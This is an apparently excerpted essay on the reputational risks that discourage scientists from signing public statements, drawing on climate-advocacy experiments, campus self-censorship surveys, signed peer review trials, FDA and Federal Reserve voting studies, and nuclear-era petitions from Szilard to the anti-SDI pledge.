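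The fear of colleagues' disapproval may be partly mistaken. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found in 2021 that most climate scientists, and most of the German and American citizens they surveyed, supported policy advocacy by climate researchers. Yet in the Eos article *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, John Kotcher, who studies science communication, described "a lot of normative pressure" in science against anything resembling advocacy. As with the psychology professors, a disapproving minority may be influential, or scientists may underestimate their colleagues' tolerance.

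### Dr Dave Wilson's Facebook posts

In 2014 Kotcher and colleagues tested whether the public really does mark scientists down for advocacy. They recruited 1,235 American adults, who read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Some read that he was a climate scientist and others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station. Each participant then read one of six Facebook posts, chosen at random, in which he promoted a recent interview. PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists the subjects of the posts:

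- a recent scientific finding
- the risks and impacts of climate change
- the pros and cons of different policies
- a general call for action
- a call to limit carbon dioxide emissions from coal-fired power plants
- a call to build more nuclear power plants

Wilson's credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power. The controversy over nuclear power explains this better than PsyPost's suggestion that people object when a scientist endorses a specific policy. His post in favor of limiting emissions from coal plants also endorsed a specific policy, and it did him no noticeable harm. Only about 200 people read each post, though, so the researchers could have missed a small loss of credibility in the other cases.

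One of Kotcher's co-authors described further limits of the study in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Participants saw only one post, not the interview itself, none of the posts was overtly partisan, and Wilson was an older white man who looked like many people's idea of a scientist. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but warned colleagues not to take it as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

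Later experiments mostly agree that mild advocacy does not harm a scientist's credibility. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues extended the test to flu, marijuana and severe weather as well as climate change. Advocating a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one. In an experiment with almost 1,000 Dutch respondents, van Sebille (2026) found that readers considered a climate scientist more credible overall when the text advocated action than when it was neutral.

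Activism seems to carry more risk. In the first of two experiments in *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism*, 491 people rated a scientist who engaged in conventional activism as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who only communicated science, though no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people rated a scientist who had engaged in civil disobedience less favorably and also trusted the scientist's field less. Protest may also influence opinion less than either side assumes. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) expected a scientist's protest to reduce Americans' support for oil and gas drilling, but it didn't in a sample of 2,856 people.

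Signing an open letter is closer to writing Wilson's milder posts than to blocking a road, so most climate scientists could probably sign one without losing the public's trust. These experiments don't show how grant reviewers or heads of department would react. Fear of losing the public's trust may still keep scientists silent, even if they have overestimated the risk.

### Abuse and threats

Some of the risks are personal. The campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 climate scientists for a 2023 report, and 39% said they had experienced online harassment or abuse because of their work. Among those who appeared in the media at least once a month, the figure was 73%. As with the surveys of COVID-19 researchers, the overall rate may be too high. The higher rate among scientists who often appear in the media suggests that visibility brings abuse, although provocative statements may attract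 both media attention and abuse.

A signatory far down a long list is much less visible than a regular television guest. Harassment is therefore a better explanation for refusing to lead a campaign than for refusing to sign a statement.

### The Oregon Petition and hidden doubt

Opponents of climate policy have used a public statement to suggest that many scientists doubt the consensus. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began mailing American scientists a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter. The mailing also included an article formatted to look like a paper in the Academy's journal. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

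The petition's organisers eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatures, about 9,000 of them from people with PhDs. But anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign, so millions of Americans were eligible, and the organisers' own breakdown listed only 39 signatories under climatology. The wording was also narrower than many people assumed. It said there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause "catastrophic heating", which someone could accept while believing that humans were warming the planet.

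In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 of the signatories who claimed a PhD in a climate-related field and identified 26 of them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign it, three couldn't remember it, one had died and five did not reply. The sample is tiny, but fewer than half of those identified confirmed that they agreed, even among the signatories with the most relevant qualifications.

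Surveys of the field estimate how many scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, whether or not they sign public statements. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported on a survey of 10,257 earth scientists, of whom 3,146 replied. They kept respondents' names private, so a doubter could answer without colleagues finding out. Overall, 82% said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among climatologists who published mostly on climate change, 75 of 77 said so. When Krista Myers and colleagues repeated the survey a decade later, agreement was 91% among earth scientists in general and 100% among those with at least 20 recent papers on climate change.

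Most of the scientists invited did not answer either survey, so a large group of doubters could have stayed away. But it would be odd for people with an unpopular opinion to pass up a private way to express it. Doubters would also have to have stayed away most often among the leading experts, who showed the least doubt. The surveys asked about human-caused warming, not catastrophe, but when *Nature* asked IPCC authors about catastrophe, more than 80% expected to see catastrophic impacts of climate change in their lifetimes.

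Bart Verheggen and colleagues surveyed 1,868 scientists in 2012 and deliberately invited some who had publicly criticised mainstream climate science. About 90% of respondents with more than ten climate-related papers said that greenhouse gases from human activity were the main cause of recent warming. Respondents who considered human influence insignificant reported the most frequent media coverage of their views.

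## Reputational risk: what changes when a name is attached

A climate scientist who fears for her credibility and a virologist who expects death threats both face reputational risk, which is the expected loss of standing, funding, work or safety from being linked to a view. An expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Several groups can punish the same signature, so the total is a sum:

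reputational risk = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that group i will punish the signer and Lᵢ is what the signer would lose if it did. Colleagues can write lukewarm references and hostile reviews. Funders can reject grant applications, employers can refuse a promotion or end a contract, and members of the public can send abuse. In some fields the stakes are higher, as for nuclear scientists who needed a security clearance or AI company staff whose contracts restrict what they say.

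Suppose a postdoctoral researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that signing a letter will keep her from getting her next job, which she values at $300,000. Her expected loss is $6,000. A tenured professor who has as much to lose but puts the chance at 0.1% has an expected loss of $300. They may agree equally with the letter, but the professor is more likely to sign.

People have to guess both probabilities when they decide whether to sign, and they may overestimate or underestimate the risk of being penalized. Honeycutt (2024), in *Silence in the Classroom*, quotes a professor at the University of Illinois, Chicago, who wanted to sign a letter calling for a ceasefire in Palestine but didn't "because I was afraid of being doxxed" (having private details such as a home address published). The professor didn't expect anyone at the university to do this, but doubted that the university would help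 if it happened. The case is clear, but it is an anecdote, like most of the evidence on the subject.

### Fears and penalties on campus

The professor was answering a survey by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation. Of the 6,269 academics who took part, 40% worried about damaging their reputations because someone misunderstood them, and 23% worried about losing their jobs for the same reason. Only 14% said they had faced discipline or threats of it for their teaching, research, talks or other speech. Dismissals must be rarer still, so the fear of losing a job looks exaggerated.

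A low rate of reported penalties may not mean that speaking out is safe, because people who fear punishment tend to keep quiet. Suppose 100 professors hold an unpopular view, 90 of them keep quiet, and five of the ten who speak up are punished. A survey of all 100 would find that 5% had been punished, although the risk for those who spoke was 50%. Formal discipline is also only part of the risk, and nobody counts the invitations and references that scientists fail to get. A Columbia professor told Honeycutt that the real fear was of being blacklisted, since "everything happens through gossip and collusion".

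FIRE compared its results with a 1955 survey from the McCarthy era, when American politicians were hunting for communists in public life. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens had sent interviewers to question social scientists across the country. Both surveys asked whether respondents had recently toned down their writing for fear of causing controversy, and FIRE concluded that self-censorship was now "four times worse".

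| | Lazarsfeld and Thielens, 1955 | FIRE, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 2,451 social scientists | 6,269 academics from most fields |
| Institutions | 165 colleges and universities | 55, including most elite private universities and many state flagships |
| Method | Interviews | Online questionnaire |
| Had toned down their writing | 9% | 35% |

The two surveys used the same wording but differed in most other ways. A frightened professor in 1955 might not have admitted to an interviewer that he was watching his words. In 2024 only 5.6% of the academics invited took part, and people with a grievance about free speech had more reason to answer a survey from a free-speech group. Fear could also have kept people away. One professor told Honeycutt that it had taken two weeks to find the courage to fill in the survey.

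A closer comparison suggests a smaller rise. In the mid-2000s the sociologist Neil Gross surveyed social science professors and found that about a third felt their academic freedom had been threatened, compared with about a fifth in 1955, according to History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom than in McCarthy era*. *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* reports that in the 1955 survey, Lazarsfeld and Thielens found widespread apprehension, but less than their funder had expected. Administrators at the better institutions had done more to defend academic freedom. An employer can therefore lower the risk of speaking even when politicians are raising it.

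### Seniority and the list of names

In every professional setting FIRE's survey covered, academics without tenure were more likely than tenured ones to say they would censor themselves. Clark and colleagues found no such difference among psychology professors, but their sample was much smaller and they asked about taboo claims. The main penalty for such claims is often contempt from colleagues, who can stop inviting a professor to conferences even if tenure protects her salary.

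Economists have another reason to expect newcomers to be more careful. In their models of "career concerns", people act partly to influence what others think of their ability. Observers know little about a newcomer, so a single act can change their opinion a lot, whereas they can judge an established scientist on decades of work. Seniority doesn't remove every risk, since the head of a large laboratory may need her next grant to pay 30 salaries.

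If junior scientists sign less often, a list of signatories will make the field look more senior than it is and may also misrepresent its opinions. Suppose a field has 200 senior and 800 junior scientists, and that among those who privately agree with a letter, 40% of the senior scientists and 10% of the junior ones sign it.

| Senior scientists who agree | Junior scientists who agree | Signatures (senior + junior) | Agreement in the whole field |
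| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 50% |
| 60 of 200 | 560 of 800 | 24 + 56 = 80 | 62% |

The letter gets 80 signatures in both cases, even though support is 12 points higher in the second. A long list of eminent signatories doesn't prove that junior scientists were afraid, because organisers usually ask eminent people first.

### Trials of signed peer review

Medical journals have run randomised trials of attaching reviewers' names to peer reviews, the assessments scientists write before an editor decides whether to publish a paper. Reviewers are usually anonymous to the paper's authors.

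In 1999 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a trial by Susan van Rooyen and colleagues, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*. They asked randomly chosen reviewers to let the authors whose papers they reviewed know who they were. About 35% of these reviewers declined to review, compared with 23% of those who would remain anonymous. The sample was small, so the true difference could have been anywhere from close to zero to 24 percentage points. Naming the reviewers had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, the time they took or whether they recommended publication.

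Walsh and colleagues ran a similar trial at a psychiatry journal, where names did affect the reviews. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open publishing, lists it among the studies that found signed reviews were of higher quality. The journal first asked its 322 reviewers whether they would take part in a trial that might reveal their names to authors. About 76% agreed, 11% refused and 13% didn't reply. The researchers then randomly chose which of the participants' reviews would be signed.

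| | Signed reviews | Unsigned reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (out of 5) | 3.35 | 3.14 |
| Courtesy (out of 5) | 4.51 | 4.27 |
| Average time spent | 2.05 hours | 1.65 hours |
| Recommended rejection | 18% | 33% |

The last row is the most relevant to open letters. Reviewers were much less likely to recommend rejection when the authors would know who they were. Some may have been hiding their real opinion, but others could have used the extra 24 minutes to find merits they would have missed. The *BMJ* trial found no such effect on recommendations, so naming reviewers may not generally make them lenient.

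The psychiatry trial also left out the people most averse to signing. The journal kept sending papers to reviewers who had refused to take part, and their reviews scored only 2.78 for quality. So the journal would not have lost its best critics by requiring reviewers to sign, though the participants may have tried harder because they knew they were in a trial.

The *BMJ* later tested a more public form of signing. In van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans's *Effect on peer review* (2010), some reviewers learned that the journal might put their signed reviews on its website. The quality of their reviews hardly changed, but they spent about 25 minutes longer on each. Of the 1,039 reviewers the researchers approached, 55% declined to take part. That is a high figure, but the researchers invited no comparison group on the old terms, so we can't tell how many declined to avoid publicity.

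A larger study suggests that scientists mind publishing their names more than publishing their opinions. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews at five journals, before and during a pilot in which the journals published the reports. Publication did not significantly reduce reviewers' willingness to review, but only about 8% agreed to be named. Some of the other 92% may have had no strong feelings and stayed anonymous by default.

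### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

Scientists deciding whether to sign a letter can often see who has already signed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accidentally provided a test of how much this matters. It asks panels of outside experts whether to approve new drugs, and until 2007 the panel members voted aloud, one after another. In 1999, a chairman asked Dr Katona to vote first on rofecoxib, a painkiller better known as Vioxx. She replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

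In 2007 the FDA switched its expert panels from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. Members now press buttons, then state for the record how they voted. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes from before and after the change. The share of unanimous votes was 48% under the old system and 29% under the new one.

To estimate how many members had been following the others, Newham and Midjord built a statistical model with two types of expert. One type votes only on their own assessment of the drug, while the other also considers the votes already cast. Nobody can follow anyone when votes are simultaneous, so they used those votes to measure how often experts agree independently. They then inferred how many were following from any additional agreement when members voted in turn, and from the order in which it appeared. They estimated that around half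 of panel members were willing to vote against their private assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of votes changed for this reason, because the earlier votes often agreed with the member's own view or weren't lopsided enough to override it.

Temporary panel members were more likely to be followers than regular ones (55% compared with 38%), which fits the idea that newcomers are more cautious. But they may not have followed out of fear. In Newham and Midjord's model, members follow earlier votes because those votes contain information about the drug, which is learning rather than preference falsification. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes the FDA's new vote as simultaneous but still public, so the reform removed the chance to copy earlier votes but left members' names attached to their own.

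There may also have been less copying than these estimates suggest. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016 and finds a similar fall in unanimity, from about 45% to 26%. It attributes the fall to members having to ask more questions beforehand because they could no longer wait to hear each other's votes. Discussions covered a wider range of topics, and once the researchers accounted for this, the direct effect of the voting method was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. The panels' advice also seems to have improved, since fewer of the drugs they recommended later had safety problems.

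Neither analysis is as reliable as a randomised trial, because the FDA changed the rules for everyone at about the same time, during a controversy over members' conflicts of interest. Evidence from one panel doesn't fit simple herding. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* looked at votes on heart devices from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority. But it left out unanimous votes, where herding would have been complete.

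### Central bankers who learned they were on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. All 19 members join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time. Votes are public and usually close to unanimous. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the votes with what members had said in meetings from 1989 to 1997. In corrected figures, voting members objected to the chairman's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, but officially voted against it only 7.5% of the time. So voting members who objected to the rate voted for it anyway in more than a third of cases.

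This looks like preference falsification, but Meade suggests other explanations. A member may think a small disagreement isn't worth a formal dissent, or that frequent dissents would weaken the central bank. The 19.3% objection rate among members without a vote suggests that people speak more freely when they don't have to vote on the record afterwards.

The committee also provided a natural experiment on publicity. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the recordings were later erased. In October 1993, while the committee was under pressure from a congressman, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publishing such records would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

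Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew the public would read their words. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts in more detail. The average member spoke 30% more words in the discussion of interest rates after learning that the transcripts would be published, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members seem to have been reading out prepared remarks instead of arguing.

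The economy also changed in those years, which could have altered how members talked. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans, because the theory of career concerns predicts that publicity should affect newcomers more. A simplified version of their equation is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + ηEᵢₜ + φ(Tₜ × Eᵢₜ) + error

Here yᵢₜ measures how member i spoke at meeting t, such as the number of questions they asked. Eᵢₜ is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and Tₜ is 1 once members knew about the transcripts and 0 before. The term αᵢ captures each member's usual habits, δₜ captures anything that affected the whole meeting, such as a recession, and η is the ordinary effect of experience. The coefficient φ measures how much that effect changed when the discussions became public.

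Compared with colleagues with 20 more years of experience, newcomers cut their questions by about half of the previous average and their statements by about a third. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and used language that Hansen and colleagues' software associated with agreeing with Greenspan. This last result is less certain, because the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant when the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who had voiced dissent.

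The results were stronger when Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional bank presidents, who worked in other cities. This makes it less likely that members had simply moved their disagreements to private conversations before the meeting, since that would have been easiest for the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan.

Publicity also had a benefit. When members presented their views of the economy early in each meeting, newcomers cited more figures and covered more topics than before, relative to veterans. Other members, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up the subjects newcomers had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that this gain in preparation was at least as important as the loss of candour.

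### From reviews and votes to open letters

Reviewing a paper and voting on a committee differ from signing an open letter. A reviewer criticises one author, who may review the reviewer's next paper, while a signatory is often one of hundreds. But the signatory's name is more exposed, because anyone can see it and a reviewer's name may be shown only to the author. Committee members are expected to say something, so pressure makes their comments blander. A scientist can ignore an invitation to sign, so the same pressure would be more likely to stop her from signing at all.

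The 1999 *BMJ* trial gives a rough idea of how much difference a name can make. In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 sympathisers asked to sign a letter did not. If attaching names put off the same share of people as in the trial, about 12 of the 70 would have signed anonymously, and the other 58 had different reasons for not signing. The number put off could be far higher for a letter that angers the signatories' employers. For a popular cause, attaching names could instead increase signatures, because people may sign partly to be seen supporting it.

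The finding most likely to apply to public statements is that newcomers are more cautious. They were more easily swayed on the FDA panels and more guarded on the Federal Reserve's committee, although neither group risked dismissal for a single remark. A letter's organisers should therefore expect to lose more junior than senior sympathisers. They can at least limit copying by keeping signatories' names private until the list closes.

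Organisers could also measure directly how much being named deters people from signing. They could invite a random half of their list to sign by name and the other half to sign without having their names published, with someone first checking that each anonymous signer belongs to the field. They could then compare how many in each half sign.

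## Nuclear scientists: petitions and polls from 1945 to the 1980s

In July 1945, scientists at one American laboratory could sign a petition about the atomic bomb and vote on its use by secret ballot. Forty years later, thousands of scientists publicly pledged to boycott a missile defence programme, and pollsters asked physicists about it by telephone. Both episodes allow a comparison between signatures and opinions given more privately, though neither was planned as an experiment. Linus Pauling's 1957 petition against nuclear tests has no matching poll, but there is good evidence of the risks he faced for organising it.

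### Szilard's petition and Daniels's poll

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. After Germany's defeat, he no longer saw a good reason to use the weapon without warning. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory asked Harry Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. The petition was secret, not a public statement, but the signatories still put their names to a criticism of their employer's likely plans.

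In a draft dated 3 July, Szilard had asked Truman not to use the bombs "in the present phase of the war". According to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people signed that version, and he rewrote it to attract more signatures. Officials later said that he had been forced to drop his call for an absolute ban. Kirstein disagrees in *False Dissenters* (2001), because even the first draft allowed the US to reconsider if Japan rejected its terms.

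That same month Arthur Compton, who oversaw the laboratory, asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to poll the staff. Eight section chiefs showed five options to members of their groups, and each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| Option (shortened) | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively make Japan surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
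| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give a demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

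Ptak (2008), a bookseller who has written about the poll, says about 250 scientists were asked, so roughly 100 did not vote.

People have used the same 150 ballots to support opposite conclusions. The first three options, which all allowed for military use, received 87% of the vote. Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll* gives that figure and quotes Ptak's complaint that interpreters stretched the results to suit themselves. But 85% chose options 2 to 5, and those voters all wanted something else to happen before full use of the bomb, or instead of it.

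Much of the dispute is about what "military demonstration" meant. Kirstein notes that it could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that officials often used it as a euphemism for bombing the full range of targets. If voters understood it in the officials' sense, Hiroshima was the demonstration, and 61% of them chose something close to what the government did. If they meant a limited strike, only the 15% who chose option 1 endorsed an attack like the one on Hiroshima.

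The ambiguity also means we can't tell how many people agreed with the petition but did not sign it. None of the options mentioned publishing surrender terms, which was Szilard's main demand. Only 58 people chose options 3 to 5, fewer than the 70 who signed the petition, so those votes aren't evidence of a large group of silent supporters. If everyone who chose option 2 also sympathised with Szilard, there were 127 sympathisers among the voters, and at least 57 of them didn't sign.

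Some people who didn't sign had already given the government similar advice. In June, the Nobel laureate James Franck and six colleagues had written a report urging a demonstration of the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Only two of the seven, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, signed the July petition. The other five were evidently willing to tell the government what they thought. They may have seen no need to repeat themselves, or they may have preferred their own proposal, because Szilard's petition did not call for a demonstration.

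The signers didn't all agree with each other. Szilard told Compton that some favoured using the bomb early, because a delay might look like concealment and make other countries distrust the US.

### What the army did about the petition

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, another Manhattan Project site, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it. According to the Nuclear Museum, officers argued that it was a security risk because it implied the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists were building the bomb, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, prevented Szilard's supporters from circulating it. Kirstein counts 87 names on petitions from Oak Ridge, where some staff wrote their own versions. There were no names from Los Alamos, but few people there had a chance to sign.

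The army also made it harder for the scientists to learn what their colleagues thought. It ordered the younger ones in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes, according to CERN Courier. In groups that small, a shared worry could not become common knowledge.

Szilard thought the signatories might get into trouble. He gave Compton six unsigned copies of the petition. He put the signed copy in a separate envelope and asked that only people authorised to open the president's mail see it. The petition never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August and then sent it to the office of the secretary of war, whose staff saw no useful purpose in passing it on.

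The army later drew up lists that classed each signatory as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when the person had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the names and job titles in his online edition of Szilard's petition, thinks the army used the lists to retaliate. Kirstein regards them as intrusive monitoring but found no evidence of a purge. The lists show that the signatories had reason to be wary, but they don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

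Junior staff were willing to sign. At least 20 of the 70 signatories were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants, and two belonged to the army's Special Engineer Detachment. Fear may have discouraged others, but restrictions on circulation and disagreement about how to use the bomb explain more of why people did not sign.

### Edward Teller's two explanations

Szilard hoped that his friend, the physicist Edward Teller, would collect signatures at Los Alamos. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), Teller wrote that he had decided to do nothing. He thought the work was so terrible that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our ...". He hoped the facts about the bomb would convince people that another war would be fatal, and he suggested that using it in combat might even be the best way to make those facts known. He also doubted that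 building the bomb gave scientists a special right to decide how it was used.

Many years later Teller described the decision differently. According to the Nuclear Museum, he told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller was "ashamed to say" that the argument had persuaded him. *Martian Perspectives* (2012), a post on a nuclear history blog, adds that he sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which is hard to reconcile with his letter.

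The letter is better evidence of his views in 1945 because he wrote it at the time. It wasn't entirely private, since military censors read the mail leaving Los Alamos, and he may have preferred not to quarrel with his director on paper. But his reasons form a considered argument against the petition, and he mentioned no threat in either account, so Oppenheimer seems to have persuaded him rather than frightened him.

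### The Oppenheimer hearing

Nine years later, Oppenheimer became the best-known example of what could happen to a scientist who gave the government unwelcome advice. In 1949 he had led a committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance, and a three-member board held a hearing the following spring. The charges concerned his past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, and the commission upheld that decision 4–1.

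The commissioners said they were acting on his character and associations, not his opinions. But scientists who advised the government could see that lawyers had questioned him for days about advice he had given in confidence. Scientists without a clearance had less to fear from such a hearing, but they could lose a job or a passport in other ways. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine, the Cornell physicist Philip Morrison had already drawn the trustees' attention by attacking investigations of scientists' loyalty and demanding that the US promise not to use the hydrogen bomb first.

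After the hearing, hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested against the treatment of Oppenheimer, their former director, although most of them needed clearances themselves. Scientists could also suffer for speaking against Oppenheimer. Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands, and many physicists shunned him for years afterwards.

### Pauling's petition against nuclear tests

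Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at the California Institute of Technology, began his petition in May 1957, three years after the hearing. It called for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that he and two colleagues first found about 22 other signatories. He, his wife, and some students and laboratory staff then sent out hundreds of copies with those names on them. "Within a month or two" he had 2,000 American signatures. He opened the petition to scientists worldwide, and in January 1958 he presented 9,235 names to the United Nations.

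Investigators took an interest almost immediately. A newspaper headline from 6 June 1957, catalogued by Oregon State University, reads "Security Probers to Quiz Pauling". By the following January only 2,875 Americans had signed, so most had done so in the first month or two. Fear could have slowed the campaign after that, but Pauling had also begun collecting signatures abroad, and the most willing Americans had probably signed first.

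Pauling had to testify before the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee in June 1960. The senators mainly wanted to know who had helped him collect signatures, since he had already submitted the signatories' names to the United Nations. He refused to say because he expected the subcommittee to use the helpers' names for reprisals, whatever it promised. According to *Anti-Test Campaign*, a newspaper report of the hearing, he said that his conscience would not let him protect himself by "sacrificing the idealistic young people" who had helped. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Linus Carl Pauling* (1960) notes that he could have gone to jail for contempt of Congress. He refused again that October, and the senators did not pursue a contempt charge.

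The penalties Pauling faced are well documented. The State Department denied him a passport in the early 1950s because of his politics, and in 1958 he gave up the chairmanship of his division at Caltech under pressure over his campaigning. Historians know much less about what happened to the thousands who only signed. The senators' interest in his helpers suggests that organising a petition was riskier than being one of its thousands of signers.

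The Harvard Crimson reported that only four Harvard professors signed the petition, two of them retired. Retired professors have no job to lose, but four people are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody recorded how many at Harvard had received the petition.

Scientists could also decline to sign because they disagreed with the petition. Time criticised it for not mentioning inspections, without which a country might keep testing in secret, and for ignoring uncertainty about the genetic effects of fallout. Some physicists, including Teller, publicly argued that the US needed more tests. Without a private poll from 1957, we can't tell how many scientists declined for such reasons and how many did so out of fear.

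An American signature was stronger evidence of conviction than one from a socialist country, because signing didn't carry the same risk everywhere. Of the first 9,235 signatures, 3,769 came from socialist countries. The Soviet government was itself calling for an end to nuclear tests, so a scientist in Moscow or Bucharest could sign without opposing official policy, and might have found it awkward to refuse.

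### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which led to a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars. Its managers invited university scientists to apply for funding. The MIT physicist Vera Kistiakowsky complained in *Physics & Society* (1986) that officials then treated taking part in the research as support for the programme.

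Some scientists pledged to boycott the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Signatories called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the pledge text published by the American Physical Society. David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, organised the boycott at Cornell. Two physicists at the University of Illinois started a parallel campaign.

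By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Graduate students usually outnumber professors in large research departments, so a smaller share of students than of professors had probably signed. Students may have been more cautious, but the difference could also be because the Cornell organisers first circulated the pledge among faculty.

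Unlike most organisers, these ones counted who had not signed. They went from department to department, so they could calculate what share of each faculty had joined:

- At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by September 1985, Physics Today reported.
- At Princeton, most of the physics and mathematics faculties signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*.
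- At Dartmouth, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Star Wars* gives a figure of 65% for physics and chemistry professors combined.
- At Harvard, a third of the physicists had signed by October 1985, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985).
- Across the top 20 physics departments, 57% of professors signed, as Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* recalls.

Signing meant giving up SDI money, which was much harder for some scientists than for others. A cosmologist was unlikely to be offered any. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, saw the programme as a way to fund his work on semiconductor crystals. An engineer like him could have a good reason not to sign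 even if he doubted that the shield would ever work.

Donald Hicks, who became an undersecretary of defense, had warned scientists who relied on military funding. At his confirmation hearing in July 1985, he told senators he did not want his department's money going to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". Kistiakowsky also worried that if SDI paid for much of graduate students' training, they might have to choose between weapons work and leaving their specialty.

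Employees of government and industrial laboratories had the least freedom to join the boycott. They rarely controlled where their funding came from, and Physics Today reported that for some, signing could amount to a promise to resign. A group of scientists therefore wrote a separate letter that asked Congress to limit the programme but did not commit signatories to refuse money. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) invited current and former laboratory staff to sign it, and promised to try to stop anyone from attributing to signatories any views that were not in the text.

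Six of the 14 sponsors of that letter were retired or identified themselves by a former post, five were Nobel laureates, and the youngest was 43. This fits the idea that established people are secure enough to go first, although organisers also choose famous sponsors to attract attention.

### What physicists told the pollsters

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, recognised that physicists might have many reasons not to sign petitions. It hired a polling firm to telephone 549 randomly selected members of the American Physical Society. The answers depended heavily on the question:

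| Question about SDI | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a step in the wrong or right direction? | 54% | 29% |
| Should the US deploy it? | 62% | 23% |
| Should the US test it? | 49% | 43% |
| Should basic laboratory research continue? | 21% | 77% |

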